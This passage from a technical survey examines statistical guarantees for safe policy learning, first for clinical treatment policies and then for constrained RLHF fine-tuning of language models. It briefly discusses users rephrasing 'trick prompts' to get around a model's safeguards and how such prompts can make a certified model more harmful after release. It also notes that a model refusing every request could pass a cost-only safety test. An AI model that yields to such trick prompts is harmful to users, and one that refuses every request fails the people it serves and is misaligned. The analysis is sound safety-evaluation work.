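To choose Γ, Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by no more than about 20 percent, though age had a larger effect. A Γ of 1.2 would be reasonable if no hidden factor affects the odds more than a typical recorded variable does, but the data can't confirm this.

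The policies were learned from data on 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, and the size of the bonus was varied. With medium bonuses, ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better than treating nobody for moderate values of Γ. With large bonuses, the robust method was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary method.

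The theorem covers one-off decisions with a single outcome, so a joint guarantee would also need a worst-case bound for each cost. The baseline must be a rule based on recorded information, such as a guideline, so it can't include what doctors notice at the bedside but don't record. A hospital could still compare a policy's worst case with the death rate its doctors actually achieved. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also maximises the worst-case gain over a chosen baseline, and *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) evaluates policies over long sequences of decisions.

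A randomised trial would remove the need to guess Γ. *Medical world models* (2026) calls for prospective validation of any policy derived from a model of clinical records. A randomised trial could do this, with a non-inferiority margin for each important harm.

### Harm hidden in an average

Suppose a new policy lowers a cost by 0.05 for 80 percent of patients and raises it by 0.15 for the other 20 percent. The average change is

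$$0.8 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.15 = -0.01,$$

so the policy passes, although one patient in five is worse off. If those patients have something in common that the records show, such as kidney disease, the hospital can require the guarantee for each group g separately:

$$J_{k,g}(\pi) - J_{k,g}(\pi_b) > -\zeta \quad \text{for every objective } k \text{ and group } g.$$

S-OPT's theorem applies to every starting state, so it protects any group whose patients don't share states with other patients. But the 750 sepsis states come from a clustering algorithm, which may put patients with and without kidney disease in the same state. H-OPT tests only overall averages and would need extra tests to protect each group. If outcomes vary as much within a group as in the whole population, the margin of error for a group with 20 percent of the patients is about 2.2 times as wide. With two objectives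 and ten groups, a candidate policy has to pass 20 tests. For one fixed candidate, each test can use the full δ, but a good policy will still often fail at least one.

Thomas and colleagues applied a group constraint outside medicine. They used records of 43,303 students to predict university grades, requiring that the average errors for men and women differ by at most 0.05. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The constrained versions kept the difference within the limit with a probability of about 95 percent.

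In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most patients never exceeded the limit for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. A few patients who started with high levels accounted for most of the variation in the total excess over the limit. The benchmark therefore also measures the share of time each patient spends within safe limits, the hours spent outside them, and the highest lactate level.

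### Harm to individuals

Even a subgroup average can hide harm. Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, compare a treatment that helps 70 percent of similar patients and harms 20 percent with one that helps 40 percent and harms nobody. If all the effects are the same size, the first has the better average, but they argue that the second is preferable when the stakes are high. They define the *treatment harm rate* as the probability that a patient does worse with treatment than without it:

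$$\text{THR}(x) = \Pr(Y_1 < Y_0 \mid X = x),$$

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and x is what the records show about the patient. A second measure, the *treatment harm quantity*, also counts how much worse the outcome is.

Nobody observes the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so even a perfect randomised trial can't determine the harm rate, the share of patients the treatment harms. If 60 percent survive with treatment and 50 percent without, the treatment may have saved 10 percent of patients and harmed nobody. The trial results would be exactly the same if it saved 50 percent and killed 40 percent who would otherwise have lived.

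One option is to limit the worst-case rate, here 40 percent, but Chaoge and colleagues consider this too conservative. They assume instead that one hidden trait, such as physical resilience, affects the outcome in the same direction with and without treatment, and that it follows a normal distribution. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average outcomes and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations, the harm rate is

$$\text{THR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0-\mu_1}{|\sigma_1-\sigma_0|}\right),$$

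where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If treatment improves the average by 5 points and raises the standard deviation from 10 to 15, the estimated harm rate is 16 percent. If the standard deviation stays the same, the rate is zero.

The team acknowledges that no data can test this assumption, and that a policy may exceed the harm limit even when its estimated harm rate does not. If there is no hidden confounding, a hospital can certify group averages from its records. To certify results for individuals, it also needs medical reasons to believe that the two outcomes are linked in a particular way.

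### Recent clinical studies with explicit constraints

Some recent work constrains physiological measurements instead of the rarity of treatments. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, learned a sepsis policy from 18,923 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The policy chooses continuous doses of fluids and vasopressors, and its reward rises as a score for organ failure falls. It has one cost for oxygen saturation below 92 percent and another for urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, and the expected total of each must stay under a fixed limit. A further constraint, the "guardian", keeps the policy close to the conditions and doses in the records.

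The estimated mortality was 1.38 percent, compared with 6.32 percent for standard care, and unsafe values of both measurements became less common. Without the guardian, the same method recommended extreme dose changes, and its recommendations almost never matched the doctors' decisions. But these results are estimates from the same kind of records as in the study by Satija and colleagues, and the constraints do not correct for hidden confounding.

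Yan and colleagues also prove that their policy is safe with high probability, but the error bound contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}},$$

where n = 13 is the number of changing patient variables, m = 2 the number of doses, and h a setting for how widely the method averages over similar records. The exponent is 28. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it would take about 80 billion records to bring this term alone down to 0.1. The program they tested also replaces the theorem's way of estimating transitions with a different one, based on the most similar recorded cases.

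*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, November 2026) uses baseline bootstrapping with far fewer patients. It draws on records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every hour, the policy can raise, lower or keep each of four settings. The method sorts the children's conditions into 100 clusters and departs from the clinicians' average behavior only for choices with a minimum number of observations (5, 10 or 15).

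| Method | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without restrictions | −0.18 | 68 percent |
| Bootstrapping, at least 5 observations | −3.04 | 20 percent |
| Bootstrapping, at least 10 observations | −3.56 | 11 percent |
| Bootstrapping, at least 15 observations | −3.56 | 9 percent |
| Imitation of the clinicians | −4.32 | 6 percent |

A higher threshold keeps the policy closer to the clinicians, as intended, but an informative guarantee would need millions of observations for each choice. The reward combines hourly stability and penalties for brain injury into a single number, so better stability could offset more injuries. A joint guarantee would treat the two separately. The team considers agreement with clinicians a sign of safety but not proof of it, and calls for validation at other hospitals before any clinical use.

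### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues' simulated insulin study avoids several of these problems. Each day is one short trajectory, and the cost measures harm directly. The algorithm had to keep low blood sugar from becoming more common. The standard algorithm often made it more common, and according to medical research the team cites, such increases could triple a patient's five-year mortality.

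The Seldonian algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, so its failure rate in this simulator is below 1.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The team could check every policy by running it in the simulator, which is impossible with hospital records. The data also had no hidden confounding, because a program chose the recorded doses with known probabilities.

A real insulin pump could produce similar records if it varied doses slightly at random, within a range approved by a doctor, and stored the probability of each dose. The patient would have to accept the pump's doses, because if she overrode them whenever she felt unwell, her reasons would again be missing from the records. The test also assumes that days are independent, but one evening's insulin can affect the next morning's blood sugar.

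## Language models required to be no more harmful than a reference model

A company that fine-tunes a language model usually wants more helpful responses without more harmful ones. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model before fine-tuning, called the *reference model*, is the baseline policy. In the usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The company uses these comparisons to train a *reward model* r(x, y) to predict which response y to a prompt x people prefer. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

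Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The harm rankings train a *cost model* C(x, y), which gives more harmful responses a higher score. Fine-tuning then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier. The team applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On test prompts that included some designed to provoke harm, annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the final model, which they also found more helpful. None of the seven fixed penalty weights the team tried, between 0.01 and 100, balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier.

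### Scoring responses before release

A developer with a cost model can sample responses from the new language model, score them, and average the scores before any user sees a response. A hospital can't do the same for an untested treatment, because its records don't show what that treatment would have done to its patients. Sampling from the new model removes the need for importance weights, which would be unusable here. If the new model makes each word of a 200-word response 5 percent more likely than the reference model does, the weight of that response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

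This works for single exchanges because the prompts don't depend on the model. In a longer conversation, the user's second message depends on the first response, so the developer would also need real or simulated users. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single exchanges.

### A pessimistic constraint and a final test

Safe RLHF has no failure probability. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added one by applying the Seldonian framework. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the available prompts into a training part and a test part. During training, it maximises the reward subject to

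$$\hat\mu_C + K(\delta)\,\hat\sigma_C \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here μ̂_C and σ̂_C are the average and standard deviation of the new model's costs, τ is a fixed limit, B is the number of responses per training step, n is the number of test prompts, and t is a percentile of Student's distribution. The constraint is deliberately pessimistic for the same reason that the general Seldonian algorithm doubles its margin while searching for a candidate.

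The finished model then answers the n test prompts. HC-RLHF returns it only if

$$\bar C + \frac{\hat\sigma_C}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \le \tau,$$

where C̄ is the average cost on those prompts. Otherwise the result is "no solution found", and the developer may go back to the reference model. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ. This is correct only for τ = 0 and is presumably a slip.) If the average cost is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most δ. With thousands of prompts, that is usually a good approximation. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the costs instead.

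The training constraint is much stricter than the test. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per step (32 on each of the team's four processors), K(δ) is about 0.50. The average cost must therefore be half a standard deviation below the limit in training, but only 0.02 standard deviations below it in the test.

### Thirty trials without a failure

The team measured the failure rate on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. They drew 30 training sets of 1,000 prompts by resampling and checked each resulting model on a large separate set. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, then with 95 percent confidence the true failure rate is below about 9.5 percent, just under the allowed 10 percent.

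All 30 candidates had also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test rejects unsafe models. The pessimistic training constraint was apparently enough on its own.

In a second experiment with Llama 3.2-3B, the team lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit at all five steps, while Safe RLHF did so at 0, −4 and −7 but not at −9 or −12. The team ran only one trial per limit, which it acknowledges is too few to estimate a failure rate.

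They also had GPT-4o mini compare responses from the Llama models. The table shows how often HC-RLHF's response lost, tied or won.

| Opponent and criterion | Lost | Tied | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, helpfulness | 11 percent | 2 percent | 87 percent |
| Reference model, harmlessness | 7 percent | 8 percent | 85 percent |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 30 percent | 15 percent | 55 percent |
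| Safe RLHF, harmlessness | 29 percent | 25 percent | 46 percent |

The advantage over the reference model is large, but the advantage over Safe RLHF in harmlessness is less certain because each row is based on only 100 prompts. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least as large as 46 wins to 29 losses would occur about 6 percent of the time.

The gain in helpfulness over Safe RLHF is surprising, because a stricter cost constraint can't raise the highest achievable reward. The gain probably reflects a difference in how well the two training runs worked. HC-RLHF doesn't certify helpfulness, since its final test covers only the cost and a model that politely refused every request could pass.

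### Testing the difference from the reference

HC-RLHF uses a fixed limit. A joint guarantee would instead compare the new model with the reference on both cost and reward. The developer has both models answer the same n test prompts and computes, for each prompt x_i,

$$D_i = C(x_i, y_i^{\text{new}}) - C(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}}), \qquad R_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{new}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

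The new model passes if

$$\bar D + \frac{\hat\sigma_D}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \le \zeta_C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar R - \frac{\hat\sigma_R}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1} \ge -\zeta_r,$$

where ζ_C and ζ_r are the slacks for cost and reward. This is the paired test for held-out records without the weights. A single fixed candidate has to pass both parts, so each can use the full δ.

Suppose that on 4,000 prompts the average cost falls by 0.30, with a standard deviation of 4, and the average reward rises by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 3. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound for the cost difference is −0.22, so the model passes the first part. The lower bound for the reward difference is −0.011, so the model fails the second part if the slack is zero but passes if it is 0.05.

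A slack of 0.05 has a concrete meaning. Reward and cost models usually follow the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the probability that people rank one response above another is

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A higher score from a cost model means a more harmful response. If the new model's reward were 0.05 lower on every prompt, people would prefer the reference model's response about 51.2 percent of the time.

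### Why a cost of zero may mean nothing

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between the costs of responses to the same prompt, so adding any number f(x) to all the costs for a prompt x doesn't change the predicted rankings. Rankings alone therefore can't determine where zero lies, and zero could lie in a different place for every prompt. The table shows two sets of invented costs that fit the same rankings equally well. The second set adds 4 to the cost of every response about picking a lock.

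| | First set of costs | Second set of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a lock, reference response | 3 | 7 |
| Picking a lock, new response | 1 | 5 |
| Insulting a colleague, reference response | −1 | −1 |
| Insulting a colleague, new response | −3 | −3 |
| Average cost of the new model | −1 | 1 |
| Average difference from the reference | −2 | −2 |

With τ = 0, the new model passes under the first set of costs and fails under the second, even though its difference from the reference is the same under both. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to state safety constraints relative to a reference model.

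The objection applies to HC-RLHF, which trains its cost model on rankings alone but treats responses with a cost above zero as harmful. In practice, f(x) isn't completely arbitrary, because one neural network scores all prompts and tends to score similar ones similarly. But training doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so the guarantee that the average cost is at most 0, or at most −12, has no clear meaning outside that cost model.

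Safe RLHF largely avoids the problem. Its annotators also labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. For each response, Dai and colleagues add the term

$$-\ln \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if harmful},\; -1 \text{ if safe},$$

to the loss that the cost model minimises. This is equivalent to comparing every response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. A cost of 2 then means an estimated 88 percent chance that annotators would call the response harmful. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out because they regarded them as artificially widening the gap between harmful and safe responses.

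The extra terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses, but only as far as the cost model is accurate. On test data from all three rounds, the model predicted the safety label correctly 85.8 percent of the time and the harm ranking 70.4 percent of the time. An average cost at or below zero also doesn't mean that harmful responses are rare. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 9, the average is zero.

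A relative limit can be too loose when the reference model is itself harmful. A model that is no more harmful than Alpaca-7B could still respond harmfully to about half of the test prompts used for Safe RLHF. A developer with such a poor reference should require the new model to be less harmful than the reference. The size of that improvement doesn't depend on where the cost scale's zero lies, but someone still has to find out how harmful the reference is to judge whether the new model is safe enough.

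### Training for a margin over the reference

Huang and colleagues build such a required improvement into training. They use safety scores g, which are costs with the sign reversed, and maximise the reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \ge b.$$

The margin b can be negative, in which case it is a slack. Training penalises distance from the reference with a weight β, and for this problem the best policy for any multiplier λ has a simple form:

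$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\,g(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives a risky response (r = 1, g = −1) half the time and a safe one (r = 0, g = 1) the other half. With λ = 0, the new model would give the risky response 73 percent of the time. With λ = 0.5, the two exponents are equal, so it gives the risky response half the time and is as safe as the reference. For its average g to exceed the reference's by a margin of 0.5, λ must be about 1.05, which reduces the share of risky responses to 25 percent.

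The developer can therefore find the right λ by reweighting responses the reference has already produced, then fine-tune the model only once. Earlier Lagrangian methods had to alternate between updating the language model and the multiplier, an approach that *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) describes as popular but often unsuccessful. The team sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ was too high, probably because small samples contain too few very safe responses.

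They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met the constraints. However, they measured the improvements with the same safety scores used in training and did not run a pass-or-fail test. Under the method's theorem, errors in the safety scores reduce the achieved margin by at most an amount proportional to the size of the errors. The theorem measures these errors on the reference model's responses, so the constant of proportionality must account for how far the new model moves away from those responses.

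A second version needs no separate reward or safety model. It trains one language model on the helpfulness rankings and another on the safety rankings, then recovers the scores from how much each model's probabilities differ from the reference's. These recovered scores contain an unknown constant for each prompt, so the method can't use a fixed limit, but it can require a margin over the reference. This version did slightly worse, mainly because the recovered scores were inaccurate.

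### Comparing whole distributions of harm

An average can hide rare but severe harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the full distribution of costs with the reference's. Ideally, every percentile of the new model's costs would be at or below the same percentile for the reference, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Their method, RAD, uses a weaker constraint that is easier to optimise:

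$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\}\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where Q(q) is the cost at percentile q. The integral adds up the improvements but ignores any percentile at which the new model is worse. If costs fall by 1 at the lower 95 percent of percentiles and rise by 20 at the top 5 percent, the integral is 0.95, although the average cost has risen by 0.05. The paper acknowledges that its measure doesn't certify dominance. Certifying it would require the integral of the *increases* to be zero.

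Developers can make severe harms count for more by giving more weight to the highest cost percentiles. In experiments, RAD reduced harm more than Safe RLHF did, and its helpfulness was competitive. It also reduced harm more on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from outside the training data. But the percentiles come from ranking responses to different prompts together, so adding a constant to the costs for one prompt can change the result. RAD therefore needs a cost model with a fixed zero, even though it compares the new model with a reference.

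Much other recent work keeps fixed limits. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on how far the trained model's cost can exceed a fixed threshold, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) enforces a fixed cost budget when the model responds, without retraining it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026) extends such limits to training. It requires that, with high probability, every version of the model run during training meets them, including versions run only to collect feedback.

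### Conformal Policy Control

Sometimes no cost model exists, and the developer learns whether a response was harmful only after someone has used it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a reference policy that is already safe enough, with records of its actions and the resulting harm. They limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action:

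$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\}.$$

In this formula, β is the cap. Suppose the reference gives a cautious response 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent, while the new model gives them 20 and 80 percent of the time. With β = 2, the cap lowers the bold response's share from 80 percent to 20 percent. The cautious response stays at 20 percent, so after rescaling each has a probability of 50 percent. A very low β gives back the reference, and a β of 8 or more leaves the new model unchanged. To generate responses with the capped and rescaled probabilities, the system draws from one of the two models and rejects some of the draws at random.

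The method chooses β using the reference model's records. It starts with a low value and raises it as long as the importance-weighted estimate of harm stays at or below a limit α. To be cautious, the estimate includes one imaginary record with the worst possible harm. With 99 equally weighted records, three of them harmful, the estimate would be (3 + 1)/100 = 4 percent. The cap also keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

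Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max\{\alpha,\,B-\alpha\}\,\epsilon,$$

where B is the largest possible harm and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.145.

Unlike the joint guarantee, this one does not cover reward. It also has no failure probability δ, because the expectation averages over the datasets used to choose β. With α = 5 percent and ε = 0, a method could produce a harmless policy from nine datasets in ten and a policy that does harm half the time from the tenth, since the average is still 5 percent. The limit α is also fixed, so if the reference does harm 1 percent of the time, the new policy may do harm five times as often.

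The theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In the experiment closest to fine-tuning, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences resembling those in protein design. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The method limited violations, and with a loose limit (α above 0.6) the model also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. The team also tested responses to medical questions, but with a related method that removes doubtful claims from finished responses instead of limiting the policy.

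### Errors in the cost model

A held-out test with a cost model certifies the model's average score, which may differ from the harm that people would see. Testing on new prompts doesn't correct this, because the cost model makes the same kinds of mistakes on them. Fine-tuning also favors responses with high rewards and low costs, so it tends to produce responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. HC-RLHF's 30 trials couldn't reveal this problem, since failures were measured with the same cost model.

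Comparing with the reference model cancels any error in the cost model that is the same for both responses to a prompt. It doesn't help if the cost model underestimates the harm of politely worded advice and fine-tuning has made the language model more polite. With 4,000 prompts, the margin for sampling error in HC-RLHF's test is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.1 standard deviations would be five times the margin.

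The developer could have people label the test responses instead. Suppose they label both models' responses to 1,000 prompts as safe or harmful, and the two models' labels differ on 10 percent of the prompts, half in each direction. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the increase in harmful responses is then about 1.3 percentage points. But people also make mistakes, and in the Safe RLHF study, annotators agreed on safety only 66.5 percent of the time. Random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If annotators mislabel 20 percent of both models' responses at random, a true increase of 2 points looks like 1.2.

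### Prompts that change after release

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that rare harmful prompts may become common and that users may rephrase requests to get around the model's safeguards.

Suppose the new model's cost is 0.1 lower than the reference's on ordinary prompts but 3 higher on a certain kind of trick prompt. If 2 percent of the test prompts are tricks, the new model's average cost is 0.038 lower than the reference's, and it may well pass. If tricks make up more than about 3.2 percent of prompts, the new model is more harmful on average than the reference. People who discover that the trick works will probably use it more often, so releasing the model can cause this increase in trick prompts.

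A separate test on trick prompts would reveal this weakness. The developer can write as many of these prompts as it likes, but only for tricks that someone has already thought of.

### Using the same test prompts again

Developers usually try again after a failed attempt. Testing each new version on the same prompts raises the probability of approving a bad one, as with H-OPT's ten mixtures.

Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts is enough if the developer learns only that a model failed and stops at the first one that passes, because the test prompts then influence the next model only through the earlier failures. This correction no longer works if the developer reads the prompts on which a model did badly and trains on similar ones, because the test prompts have in effect become training data.

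Using new prompts for every attempt avoids that problem, and new prompts are much cheaper than new patient records. The developer still has to divide δ among the attempts. With 20 planned attempts, each test has a level of 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent, so it needs about four times as many prompts for the same margin.
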